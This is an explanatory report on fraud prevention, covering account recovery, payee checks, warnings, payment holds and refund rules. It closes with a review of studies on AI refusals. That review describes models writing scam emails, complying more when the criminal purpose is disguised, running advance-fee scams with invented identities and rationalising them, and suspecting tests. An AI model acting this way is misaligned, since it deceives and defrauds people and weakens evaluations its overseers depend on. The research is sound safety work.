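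Delaying account recovery mostly affects honest customers. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 recovery requests a month, 20 of them from criminals, and makes everyone wait a week. Honest customers lose nearly 70,000 days of access, or about 3,500 days for every criminal attempt. These figures are invented, but any bank can do the same calculation with its own. A week's wait may be reasonable for a savings account, but it would be unacceptable for the account a customer pays rent from, unless she can still make small payments while she waits.

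#### A second approver

A help desk can require a second person, usually the employee's manager, to approve each reset. If the manager approves by phone, a criminal can clone the manager's voice as well as the employee's. If the manager has to approve the request after signing in with a passkey, the criminal must either steal the manager's access or deceive the manager too. The manager should speak to the employee before approving, preferably face to face, because Microsoft found attackers messaging colleagues from accounts they had taken over.

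The approver must also be someone other than the person requesting the reset. Two sites in the lockout study asked the account's owner to approve the reset, but the researchers were the only users of those accounts. The approval request came to their own inbox, so they approved it and regained access. The same problem could arise with a sole trader or a company's only administrator, so the software should reject an approval from whoever made the request.

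Consumers could recover an account by having a friend or relative vouch for them. In a 2009 laboratory study that Amft and colleagues cite, 17 of 19 participants recovered their accounts this way, though some users forgot whom they had chosen. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, relatives sometimes steal from each other, and some people have nobody suitable to ask. A bank could offer this method as an option alongside others.

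#### In-person and document checks

Requiring a visit to a branch or an IT office makes a cloned voice useless. A forged identity card may still fool the clerk, but the criminal has to appear in person, on camera, for every account he wants, so he can't attack thousands of people from abroad. For office staff, this is also the quickest strong check, because a colleague who knows the employee can confirm her identity in a minute.

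Checking a photograph of a document is much weaker. Image-generating AI makes forgeries easier to produce. In a 2022 demonstration cited by Amft and colleagues, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, defeated identification by video call. A video call with the employee's manager can also be defeated if the criminal can imitate the employee's face and voice.

Document checks also lock out many honest people. The researchers lost 13 of the 71 test accounts (18%) because they refused to send identity documents or similar papers. A real customer might be unable to send them because her phone and identity card were stolen together or destroyed in a house fire. Some countries, including the United States and Switzerland, do not require citizens to own an identity card. A site that knows only a customer's email address also has nothing to compare a document with.

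Banks are better placed to verify identity during account recovery, because they usually check it when opening an account and can compare a new document with those records. But branches cost money to run, and customers who are housebound, abroad or far away may be unable to visit one. For these customers, a bank could combine a call-back with a waiting period, or send a trained employee to the home of someone whose whole income depends on the account.

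#### Limits on a recovered account

Every check will sometimes let an impostor through, so sites should also limit what anyone can do just after recovering an account. For the first few days, a bank could allow card purchases and regular bill payments but block large transfers, new payees and changes to contact details. An employer could likewise block changes to salary account numbers and restrict administrator rights. Because these limits also apply to the real owner, they work no matter how convincing the impostor is.

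Temporary limits on a recovered account work best when the owner is likely to notice the recovery before the limits end, because otherwise the criminal can wait until they expire. The limits also have to cover what the attacker wants. A transfer limit would not have helped the companies in Microsoft's report, whose attackers wanted documents. In one case the intruder was requesting access to the company's document sites 11 minutes after signing in. An employer would have to restrict bulk downloads from the moment of recovery, which may leave an honest employee unable to do part of her job for a day or two.

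For a bank customer, the most sensible arrangement is to have two passkeys. If she loses both, she should be able to make small payments immediately, while the bank sends notices and keeps larger payments restricted. She could shorten the wait by visiting a branch. For an employee who can change salaries or reset other people's accounts, a manager should approve the recovery with a passkey and someone should hand over the new hardware key in person, even if that means waiting until Monday. An employer can make that wait less disruptive by having at least two people who can run the payroll.

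## Checks and delays on payments that victims approve

Two passkeys and a well-protected recovery process can't stop a customer from sending her savings to a criminal who has persuaded her to do so. In an authorised payment scam, the real customer makes the payment from her own device, so the bank has to judge the payment itself. According to The Edge Singapore, 86% of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2024 involved transfers that victims made themselves.

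Suppose a customer is about to send £20,000 to an "investment manager" she met online two months ago. Her bank can check the payee's name, warn her, hold the payment or phone her. Some banks also let customers lock part of their savings in advance, or name a relative for the bank to call.

### Checking the payee's name

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name before a euro transfer, at no extra charge. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the procedure:

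1. The customer enters the payee's name and account number.
2. Her bank asks the payee's bank whether the two belong together.
3. The payee's bank answers "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". After a close match, she sees the name the other bank holds.
4. She decides whether to pay.

Britain's largest banks have run a similar check, confirmation of payee, since 2020. It already covered around 90% of transactions before regulators extended it to more firms in 2023 and 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). (APP stands for "authorised push payment", a transfer that the customer approves.) The evaluation's data begin in April 2023, so it could not measure the check's initial effect.

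Most of the European evidence covers how much the checks are used. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026) reports that the Latvian central bank's service handled 57.4 million checks in its first five months. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. An incorrect transfer may result from a mistyped account number, so the survey does not show how much fraud the checks stopped.

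Results from Luxembourg suggest why a mismatch is a weak sign of fraud. ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* reports that 60% of checks there gave a full match, 19% a close match, 14% no match and 7% no answer. At that rate, a million payments would produce 140,000 "no match" results. In Britain, about 100 payments in a million were scams in 2021, so nearly everyone who sees a mismatch is making a legitimate payment, perhaps to a business that trades under another name. Customers who learn this from experience will tend to ignore the warning.

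A check that the payee's name matches the receiving account is still worth having against false invoices, but a fraudster posing as an investment manager can get round it by telling the customer the real name on the account.

### Warnings

The best field evidence on warnings comes from Alipay, China's largest payment platform. *Mental States*, a 2022 study of scam victims, describes a two-month experiment on users whose payments Alipay's fraud system had flagged. About 4 million saw the existing warning, headed "Beware of Fraud". Alipay randomly chose 43,015 others to see a warning that the payment was very likely a scam, that the other person might be using a false identity and that the money would be hard to recover. A further 153,470 saw one headed "You may be scammed", which named particular tricks and told users to verify the order on the official platform before paying.

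Fraud followed 0.24% of the existing warnings, 0.13% of the first new version and 0.17% of the second, so the new versions reduced fraud by about 46% and 29%. The study states larger improvements. It gives the fraud rates without a unit, but its statistical tests make sense only if they are percentages.

The new warnings also deterred more customers from making safe payments. With the existing warning, 94.6% of users went ahead with safe payments, compared with 90.4% and 90.9% for the new ones. For every 100,000 warnings, the first new version prevented about 110 frauds and stopped about 4,200 extra safe payments, or 38 for each fraud prevented. Many of those customers probably paid later, so fewer safe payments were lost than these figures suggest.

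In the same study's interviews with victims, about 53% had seen a warning from the payment platform while they were paying, 35% had skipped it and 12% had asked the scammer about it. They tended to assume that it was a general notice or a fault in the app. The percentages fit a group of only 17 or 34 people, but they illustrate that people who don't think they are being scammed have little reason to read a warning about scams.

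Changing what the customer can do next may work better than changing the wording of a warning. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested this on nearly 9,000 British adults using an imitation banking app. Each participant handled three payments, one of them fraudulent, and had a financial incentive to make only the honest ones.

In an app resembling those on the market, 22% of participants made the fraudulent payment. Messages about how much they could lose reduced this by about four percentage points, and had no significant effect by the third payment. Prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank reduced it by 12 points, but the share of honest payments that went ahead also fell, from 57% to about 43%. The best version showed the buttons and gave warnings mainly on risky payments. With it, 4%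 of participants made the fraudulent payment, and 50% of honest payments went ahead.

A real bank should expect a much smaller effect. Participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent, the frauds contained visible clues, and nobody was on the phone urging them to hurry. Only 57% of honest payments went through in the ordinary app, which shows how suspicious participants were.

Still, the finding that warnings wear off supports showing fewer of them. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, makes the same case for removing warnings from low-risk payments. Banks' own figures are a poor guide to which warnings to keep. For example, *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025), from the Australian bank NAB, reports that over two months customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing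 alerts. There was no comparison group, and some of those payments may have been legitimate.

### Holding a suspicious payment

A hold gives the bank time to review a payment rather than just display a message. The bank's software gives each payment a risk score, using signs such as a new payee, an unusual amount or a receiving account with a bad history. If the score is high, the bank holds the payment while an employee reviews it. The employee may phone the customer and ask how she met the payee, whether anyone has told her what to say, and whether she has been able to withdraw any profits. The bank then releases or cancels the payment.

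British banks used to have little time to check suspicious payments, because the law generally required them to complete a payment by the end of the next working day. UK Finance argued for more time in an undated paper for the government. At one bank that already held payments past the deadline, staff resolved 92% of confirmed scam alerts on the same day and about 5% after the deadline. Another bank cancelled any payment it had not resolved in time, which happened with 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8% of all alerts, and the bank never found out what happened in the other 30%. Those customers may have reconsidered or paid through a different bank.

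The government has since allowed banks to delay a suspicious payment for up to three more days. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, tell the customer about the delay and how to end it, and compensate them for any interest or late fees (Finextra, *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*). The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks' conduct, proposed counting how many delayed payments customers later completed when it consulted on guidance for these delays (FCA (2024)). That would be a useful measure of false alarms. But two years later, Frontier Economics could not get comparable figures from banks on how many payments they delayed or how many of those were legitimate, so nobody outside the banks can say how well the longer delays work.

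### How many honest payments a hold delays

According to UK Finance's paper, 0.0098% of payments over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, were authorised payment scams in 2021. Banks' software raised alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. That is roughly 98 scams and 400 to 2,000 alerts per million payments.

Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments in every million and catches half the scams. It has held 49 scams and 951 honest payments, or about 19 honest payments for each scam. The share of held payments that are really scams is

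*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of all payments that are scams, *s* is the share of scams the rule catches, and *f* is the share of honest payments it holds by mistake. Here *p* is 0.0098%, *s* is 50% and *f* is about 0.095%, which gives 4.9%. The rule leaves more than 99.9% of honest payments alone, yet 95% of the payments it holds are honest, because there are so few scams to find.

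The table shows what happens when the bank makes the rule stricter or looser. The shares of scams caught are invented.

| Payments held per million | Share of scams caught | Scams held | Honest payments held | Honest payments per scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30% | 29 | 371 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 49 | 951 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 70% | 69 | 1,931 | 28 |

Going from 1,000 holds to 2,000 catches 20 more scams and delays 980 more honest payments, or 49 for each extra scam. A bank deciding whether to loosen its rule should use this figure rather than the average of 28. If each review takes 15 minutes, the extra holds also require 250 hours of staff time, or 12.5 hours for each extra scam.

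These figures probably make holds look worse than they are. The 98 scams include only those that succeeded, because UK Finance does not collect figures on the payments banks prevented. If criminals attempted twice that many, a bank that held 1,000 payments and caught half the scams would delay about nine honest payments for each scam it caught.

Scams also differ in size. In the same paper's analysis of seven banks, purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive, made up 55% of cases but only 15% of losses. Investment scams made up 6% of cases but 22% of losses. A bank can therefore ignore most small purchases and concentrate on large, unusual transfers. Investment and romance scams together would account for only about eight payments in a million, so false alarms would make up an even larger share of alerts, but each scam stopped might save someone's pension.

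The harm from a false alarm also varies, from the nuisance of an overnight hold on a transfer between friends to staff going unpaid because their company's payroll was held. One British payment firm told Frontier Economics that it was "stuck between a rock and a hard place" over business customers, whose payments are usually larger and more urgent.

### Waiting periods and locked savings

A cooling-off period delays everyone who takes a certain step, whether or not the payment looks suspicious. For example, a bank could make customers wait a day before paying a new payee more than £1,000, or before a higher transfer limit takes effect. The bank doesn't have to recognise the scam, so a criminal can't avoid the wait by making the payment look ordinary. The drawback is that honest customers have to wait too.

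There is little published evidence on how much fraud such waits prevent. *How to Combat Cyber Scams?* (Li and Meng, 2023), a registered trial, could have provided some. It was designed to assign about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform to one of five measures, including general and personalised warnings, a 15-minute cooling-off period and a block that users could lift by confirming a series of details. The registry entry has no results. Fifteen minutes is also very short compared with the two months a scammer may spend befriending a victim.

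Singapore has gone further than most countries in slowing large transfers. In October 2025 it introduced a measure that lets banks hold or reject some transfers from accounts with at least S$50,000, according to Nanyang Technological University (2025).

Singapore's banks also offer Money Lock, which lets a customer set aside part of her balance so that nobody, including her, can transfer it online. To unlock it, she may have to visit a branch or a cash machine, depending on the bank, and then wait for the bank to process the request (MoneySense's *Money Lock feature*). By June 2025, more than 370,000 customers had locked over S$30 billion, according to Fintech News Singapore. The average is about S$81,000 each, so people are using it for substantial savings.

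These figures measure use, not losses prevented, and people who lock their savings may be more careful than most. Locked savings should work very well against account takeover, because a thief with full online access still can't reach the money. They protect less against a scam in which the victim is willing to go to the branch, but the trip takes time, and she may meet an employee who can ask what the money is for.

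### When the victim sides with the scammer

Scammers prepare their victims for these checks and delays. They may say that the bank's staff are corrupt or that the bank wants to keep the victim's money, and tell the victim to describe the payment as a loan to a cousin. AI could make this coaching cheaper and quicker, for instance by suggesting answers while the victim is on the phone to the bank. Banks would then catch fewer scams by asking questions that a coached victim can answer.

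UK Finance describes several such victims, including an 82-year-old woman who wanted to send £475,000 to a "friend" so that he could buy a house. When her bank refused, she proposed a joint mortgage, then buying the house herself, then returning the money to her investment bank and sending it from there. Both banks refused to pay him. It took a police visit and help from her family to convince her that this was a scam.

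Another customer, aged 76, lost £262,000. Her bank blocked her account several times, and police met her at the branch, but she kept insisting that her bitcoin investment was genuine. The bank believed it had no legal power to hold her money any longer. UK Finance chose these cases to argue for longer holds, so they don't show how often repeated interventions stop a fraud.

They do suggest that relatives can sometimes succeed where a bank cannot. A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance, whom the bank may call if it suspects a scam. The contact doesn't need access to the account or the power to stop a payment. Banks should ask for a name when the customer opens the account, because a customer already caught up in a romance scam might name the scammer. Trusted contacts have the same drawbacks as relatives who vouch for someone in account recovery.

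Under a law in force since July 2025, police in Singapore can order banks to restrict a person's accounts against her wishes if they believe she is being scammed. The order stops transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit, but she can still get money for living expenses. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. Some members of parliament called the measure intrusive, according to MyJoyOnline, but the police said victims often refused to believe warnings.

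The police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Nine were still in effect. The police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed to be at risk, and two had expired after five extensions. The two expired orders suggest that some people still believe the scammer after about six months. Twelve orders can have had little direct effect on Singapore's total losses, though they may have protected most of what those 12 people owned.

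### Making banks pay for scams

Banks choose how many payments to hold and how many staff to employ, so it matters who bears the loss when a scam payment goes through. In Britain, refunds for these scams used to be largely voluntary. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from a claim, and can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning. They can do neither if a vulnerability made it harder for the customer to protect herself.

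The even split matters because the receiving firm often provided the criminal's account. Before the rule, that firm usually lost nothing when stolen money passed through. Frontier Economics found that after the rule, firms put more effort into spotting "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. One firm that had not joined the earlier voluntary refund scheme said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". Its new controls included holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. By contrast, firms said the regulator's published rankings of their fraud performance had little influence on what they spent.

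After the rule took effect, the value of scams over Faster Payments fell about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. Scam losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in total payments cannot explain the change.

The evaluation had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics relies partly on differences between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest reduced theirs by at most 23%. The threat of paying refunds could explain this pattern, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards anyway, and those with weak controls had the most room to improve. The interviews make a real effect likely, though perhaps not the full 21%.

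The estimate also leaves out many slow scams because, to keep the comparison fair, it counts only those that victims reported within six months. Investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light. This delay helps explain why UK Finance, which counts claims when banks close them, shows losses rising in 2025. It less convincingly explains the 22% rise in authorised scam losses in the first half of 2026, since by then a growing share of claims must have involved payments made under the new rule, so some of the early improvement may not have lasted.

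Frontier Economics estimates the extra cost to firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This estimate excludes the time honest customers lose to holds, which nobody has measured, and the distress victims avoid.

The share of losses refunded to victims also rose, from 54% to 65%. The regulator's figure is higher, at 88% up to March 2026 (PSR (2026)), because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Refund rates still range from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms record claims differently.

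The rule may soon change. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, takes a different approach. It is designed to put duties on phone companies and online platforms as well as banks, and to make them compensate victims when they fail to meet them. That would give platforms that profit from scam adverts a reason to remove them, which the British rule does not.

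### Do refunds make customers careless?

Scam losses fell after October 2024, and they fell most at firms with the highest fraud rates, many of which had been outside the voluntary scheme. Some banks objected that customers who expect a refund will take less care, but that should have increased scams, particularly at firms that had rarely given refunds before.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5% by value because they believed the customer had invented the scam. However, these rates are weak evidence. Gross negligence is hard to prove, and one bank said it had never rejected a claim on this ground because the threshold was so high. Another firm rejected 32% of its cases for gross negligence, which probably reflects the firm's policy more than its customers' behaviour.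 A few firms suspected that false claims had risen but could not prove it.

A more important limitation is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey were aware of the rule, and the prospect of a refund could not have made the others careless. The data show that the rule did not cause widespread carelessness in its first year, but we can't predict from them what will happen once most people know about it.

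The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as fake online sales. Customers may have become careless because they expect refunds, or criminals may be asking for several small payments instead of one large one. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for large losses. Someone who believes they have found a partner or a good investment does not expect to need a refund, and most victims suffer lasting distress even when they get their money back.

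### Cryptocurrency, foreign accounts and cash

The British rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts. A scammer can exploit the last two exclusions by having the victim open a cryptocurrency account in her own name, pay into it from her bank and then send the coins on. The name check gives a match because the cryptocurrency account is hers.

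Scam payments from personal accounts to foreign ones rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, an estimate based on firms that handle just over half of Faster Payments. If the new rule caused the whole £39 million rise in foreign payments, that displacement would cancel about half of the £73 million reduction. This is probably too pessimistic, because scams were growing for other reasons too. The cryptocurrency losses were already rising before the Payment Systems Regulator settled the rule in December 2023, and the evaluation's total already includes many of them.

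Some banks have limited or blocked payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. This hinders scams that are hard to detect individually, but it also restricts customers who want to buy cryptocurrency legitimately.

Other criminals have switched from electronic payments to cash and valuables. Singapore's police have reported impersonation scams in which scammers pressured victims to withdraw cash, buy gold bars or hand valuables to a supposed investigator. In China, tighter controls on electronic payments have led scammers to collect cash and gold through delivery apps, with losses of hundreds of millions of yuan since late 2023 (Caixin Global's *Digital Scammers Find Analog Opportunity Exploiting Delivery Rules* (2025)). The drivers rarely inspect the parcels. Cash is harder to collect on a large scale than bank transfers because a courier can visit only so many homes in a day, but no bank can recall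 a parcel once it has gone. Banks therefore need to ask the same questions about a large, unusual cash withdrawal as about a transfer.

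## Model refusals and how often they stop help with fraud

Banks' checks on payments and withdrawals begin only after a criminal has persuaded the victim. A refusal could stop the fraud earlier, when the criminal asks an AI model for persuasive wording. Test results on how often this works vary widely, largely because researchers asked the models to do different things.

### How developers produce a refusal

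Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual process to Reuters, whose 2025 investigation of chatbots and phishing appears in Carrier Management:

1. Filters check the user's request before it reaches the model.
2. If the request passes, the model responds. Its developer has trained it to be helpful but to decline harmful requests.
3. More filters check the response before the user sees it.

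The training usually starts with a written policy on what the model should decline. Developers then train the model to refuse or flag such requests, using human-written and AI-generated examples based on that policy, according to *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026). They can train the filters the same way.

A user may notice whether the model refused or a filter was triggered. A model refuses by writing a reply that declines to help, while a filter may lead to an error message or an answer from a different model, as OpenAI explains to customers whose security work triggers its filters.

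Training makes a refusal likely but does not guarantee it. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Reuters that training a model is "more like training a dog" than writing a rule book. Reuters' reporters sometimes found that a model refused a request in one chat and granted it minutes later in another. A refusal rate therefore overstates the protection against someone who keeps asking. If a model refused nine requests in ten at random, someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

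Developers also decide how cautious a model should be, and competition pushes them towards leniency. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. But a developer that runs its own model can correct a failure for every user at once. Google retrained Gemini after Reuters reported that the model had written a phishing email, but would not say what it had changed.

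### Why fraud is a hard case

In the opening example, a bank and a criminal might both have asked a model to write the same text message about a suspicious payment. The message is fraudulent only if the sender is an impostor, and the model may have no way to check that.

If a criminal and a bank make identical requests, training cannot teach a model to refuse only the criminal's. A model that refuses half of the criminals' requests will, on average, also refuse half of the bank's. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people ask for such a message in a month and 50 of them are criminals. A model that turned away 25 of the criminals would also turn away about 4,975 honest users, or 199 for each criminal. In the earlier example of payment holds, the bank delayed only 19 honest payments for each scam. Payment holds affect fewer honest customers because scam payments tend to differ from honest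 ones, for example by going to a new payee.

A model can recognize fraud more easily when the conversation contains evidence of it, such as a stated plan to steal or an earlier question about the target's savings, but the criminal decides how much to reveal. Three former forced workers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. A model that refused to translate friendly messages would also turn away millions of honest people.

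*A Content-Based Framework* suggests weighing how much a request would contribute to an attack, and how risky that attack is, against the request's value to defenders and how often legitimate users make it. It also considers the request's technical complexity. The framework was designed for cybersecurity, but the same reasoning would probably allow the bank message, because honest people often need such texts and a criminal could write one in a few minutes without AI. Sign-in and payment checks would then have to guard against the fraudulent copies.

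### Asking models for help with a fraud

The largest of three recent studies, by Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, looks reassuring. They tested how much 14 models would help someone planning a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. For each scenario, they wrote a sequence of 12 requests, two for each of the six stages of fraud described earlier. One version stated the criminal purpose and another disguised it. The researchers also varied the supposed criminal, from an amateur working alone to an organised group, and had police and policy experts check the scenarios. They ran 1,674 sequences and collected 20,088 responses.

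Another AI model graded how usable each response was, on a scale from 1 to 6. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that needed more work 3, and material ready for immediate use 4. Scores of 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks. Of all responses, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.

The 88.5% includes answers that were too general to use as well as refusals. On a separate scale for information, 67.5% of responses were refusals or offered no more than a basic web search would. The remaining third organised the information better than a basic search would. However, the researchers relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find and did not compare the models with people using search engines.

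Two of the 14 models were versions with their safeguards removed. Of their responses, 22.5% were ready to use, about four times the overall rate. This is good evidence that safeguards reduce help with fraud, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the study did not test either model alongside its exact original. Both models were also fairly small, which may be why more than three quarters of their responses were still not ready to use. A more capable model without safeguards could help a criminal considerably more.

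Disguising the purpose raised the usability score by an average of 0.86 points. The effect was largest for identity theft, where the requests were more technical and the average rose from 1.17 to 1.89. When the purpose was explicit, models were slightly more helpful with chief executive impersonation (1.62) and romance scams (1.46) than with identity theft. Mai and colleagues suggest that legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart in social deception.

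The choice of model affected scores more than the disguise did. With disguised requests, average scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a version of Llama without safeguards. Newer and larger models did not consistently score higher, which suggests developers can make models more capable without making them more helpful to fraudsters.

The study probably understates what a persistent criminal could get. The researchers fixed every request in advance, whereas a criminal would follow up on the most promising answers. They also tried only simple ways of getting past safeguards, and they tested only text.

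### Sending the results to real people

Heiding and Lermen ran a smaller study but tested the resulting messages on people. They first sent each of six models 40 requests for scam messages aimed at older people, in four styles ranging from openly criminal to disguised. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to comply. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one style. The percentages for individual models are imprecise because each style had only ten requests. The researchers counted a deceptive message as compliance even if the model added a warning not to misuse it, which is sensible because a criminal can delete the warning.

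The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people clicked on a link. That is 11% of the volunteers but 4.5% of the emails. With so few people, the true rate for similar volunteers could be from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful and lowered the rate. But Reuters' reporters had generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal might, which may have raised it.

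Nobody in the study received emails written by people, so the study can't show whether AI made the emails more effective. Reuters reports that when clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent simulated phishing emails to staff, 5.8% succeeded. That is close to the 4.5% in this study, although office workers and retired volunteers may behave differently.

In the experiment, refusals did not prevent emails good enough to get clicks. The links only opened a page explaining the study, so the experiment could not measure how many of those clicks would have led to theft.

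### Ten models in the role of the scammer

Both of those studies treated the model as an assistant to a human criminal. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether models would do the scammer's talking themselves in a simple advance-fee fraud, in which a seller offers something for free, charges for delivery in advance and never delivers.

Squire, of the security company F-Secure, told ten current models to play someone giving away patio furniture and to get the buyer to pay for delivery. The instructions never used the word "scam" and did not try to disable safeguards. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each character, for a total of 1,200.

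The simulated buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn. The table shows how each model's 120 conversations ended.

| Model playing the seller | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
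| Kimi K3 | 99 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 92 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89 | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 55 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 7 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Only Grok refused every time. Opus seldom refused, but it usually protected the buyer by agreeing to payment on delivery. Counting only refusals and warnings would make Muse look much safer than Opus, yet Muse's buyers paid more than twice as often as Opus's. Squire therefore recommends scoring models by what happens to the other person's money.

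GPT also let some buyers pay on delivery, but only the guarded ones. All 90 of its conversations with the other three characters ended in payment. This does little to protect real victims, because it mainly helps people who are already refusing to pay in advance.

Even the guarded buyer, a character who wanted evidence of a real, traceable person, could be fooled. The instructions gave the seller no full name or phone number to offer, but Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM made up identities, and the guarded buyer paid in 46 of its 90 conversations with them. A name or number given in a chat therefore doesn't show that a seller is genuine. A payment service that releases the money only after delivery would protect the buyer whoever wrote the messages.

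In 472 conversations, the seller's reasoning or messages described the arrangement as a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these and paid in the other 133. In some of the 133, the seller had reasoned that it was being honest. Claude Sonnet, for example, wrote in its reasoning, "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

That reasoning has some basis, because the instructions presented the furniture as real and some honest sellers do charge for delivery. The scenario suggested fraud but didn't prove it. Squire did not test an honest version, so the study can't show whether Grok would also refuse to help a seller who really had the furniture and could deliver it.

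Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost about $18, or 1.5 cents each. The smallest advance payment the seller asked for was $35, so one payment in roughly 2,300 conversations would cover the cost of the models. A real scammer would also need marketplace accounts, listings that pass moderation and a way to move the money. Conversations with real people might also take longer.

### Why the results look so different

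| | Mai and colleagues | Heiding and Lermen | Squire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Answer 12 requests for advice and materials | Write a scam message | Conduct the whole conversation with a buyer |
| **Models** | 14, mostly from 2025 | 6, from 2025 | 10, current in November 2026 |
| **How the request looked** | Openly criminal in one version, disguised in another | Four styles, from openly criminal to disguised | An ordinary selling job |
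| **What the researchers measured** | How usable each response was | Whether the model complied, then whether people clicked | Whether the simulated buyer paid |
| **Main result** | 5.6% of responses ready to use | 12 of 108 people clicked | Buyer paid in 61% of conversations |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap. To score well in the UK study, a model had to produce polished materials or specialist advice. Squire's models only had to chat about furniture and ask for money, which any of them could do. A criminal running a romance scam needs help keeping the conversation going far more than a manual on fraud, so Squire's result is more worrying for long scams.

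Many of the UK requests were also easy to refuse because they openly mentioned a crime. But most models still scored low on the disguised requests, so wording can't explain the whole difference.

The evidence does not show that models became more willing to help with fraud between 2025 and 2026. The UK study found no clear trend towards more help from newer models, and Grok seems to have become less willing. It wrote phishing emails for Reuters in 2025, but a later version refused in all 120 of Squire's conversations. The tasks were different, so this does not prove that Grok became safer overall, but it shows that a developer can get a current model to refuse this particular scam consistently.

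The gap also looks larger than it is because the UK figure is a share of individual responses, while Squire's 61% is a share of whole conversations. A criminal might need only one good response out of the 12 in a sequence. If ready-to-use responses were spread at random, a rate of 5.6% would mean that about half of the sequences contained at least one. The true share is probably lower, because such responses are likely to cluster in the models without safeguards.

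None of the three studies followed real criminals, so none measured how many thefts refusals prevent.

### What simulated victims cannot show

Squire's instructions told every buyer to want the furniture and set out what would persuade that character to pay. The 61% result therefore depends on the mix of characters and does not estimate how many people would fall for the scam. If all the buyers had been the most trusting type, 76% of conversations would have ended in payment, compared with 17% if they had all been guarded. Nobody knows which mix best represents real marketplace users.

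The buyers also knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them more cooperative. Real people can ask a friend, look at the seller's profile or lose interest, and their bank may question the payment. Some people may also be more vulnerable than any of the characters, for instance if they are lonely or short of money.

Using the same model as both seller and buyer makes sellers harder to compare. A high payment rate might mean that the model is a willing scammer, a gullible buyer or both. Squire suggests pairing every seller with the same buyer model in future tests.

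In 35 conversations, Muse stopped selling and warned the buyer about the scam, but the buyer, also Muse, treated the warning as a possible prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in text to hijack a model. A human buyer would probably not dismiss a warning for that reason, though the alert studies described earlier found that people ignore warnings for other reasons.

The sellers may have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Their reasoning showed this suspicion in 90 of the 934 conversations where it was readable, mostly with Opus and Kimi. According to Squire, this may have made the models look slightly safer than they are.

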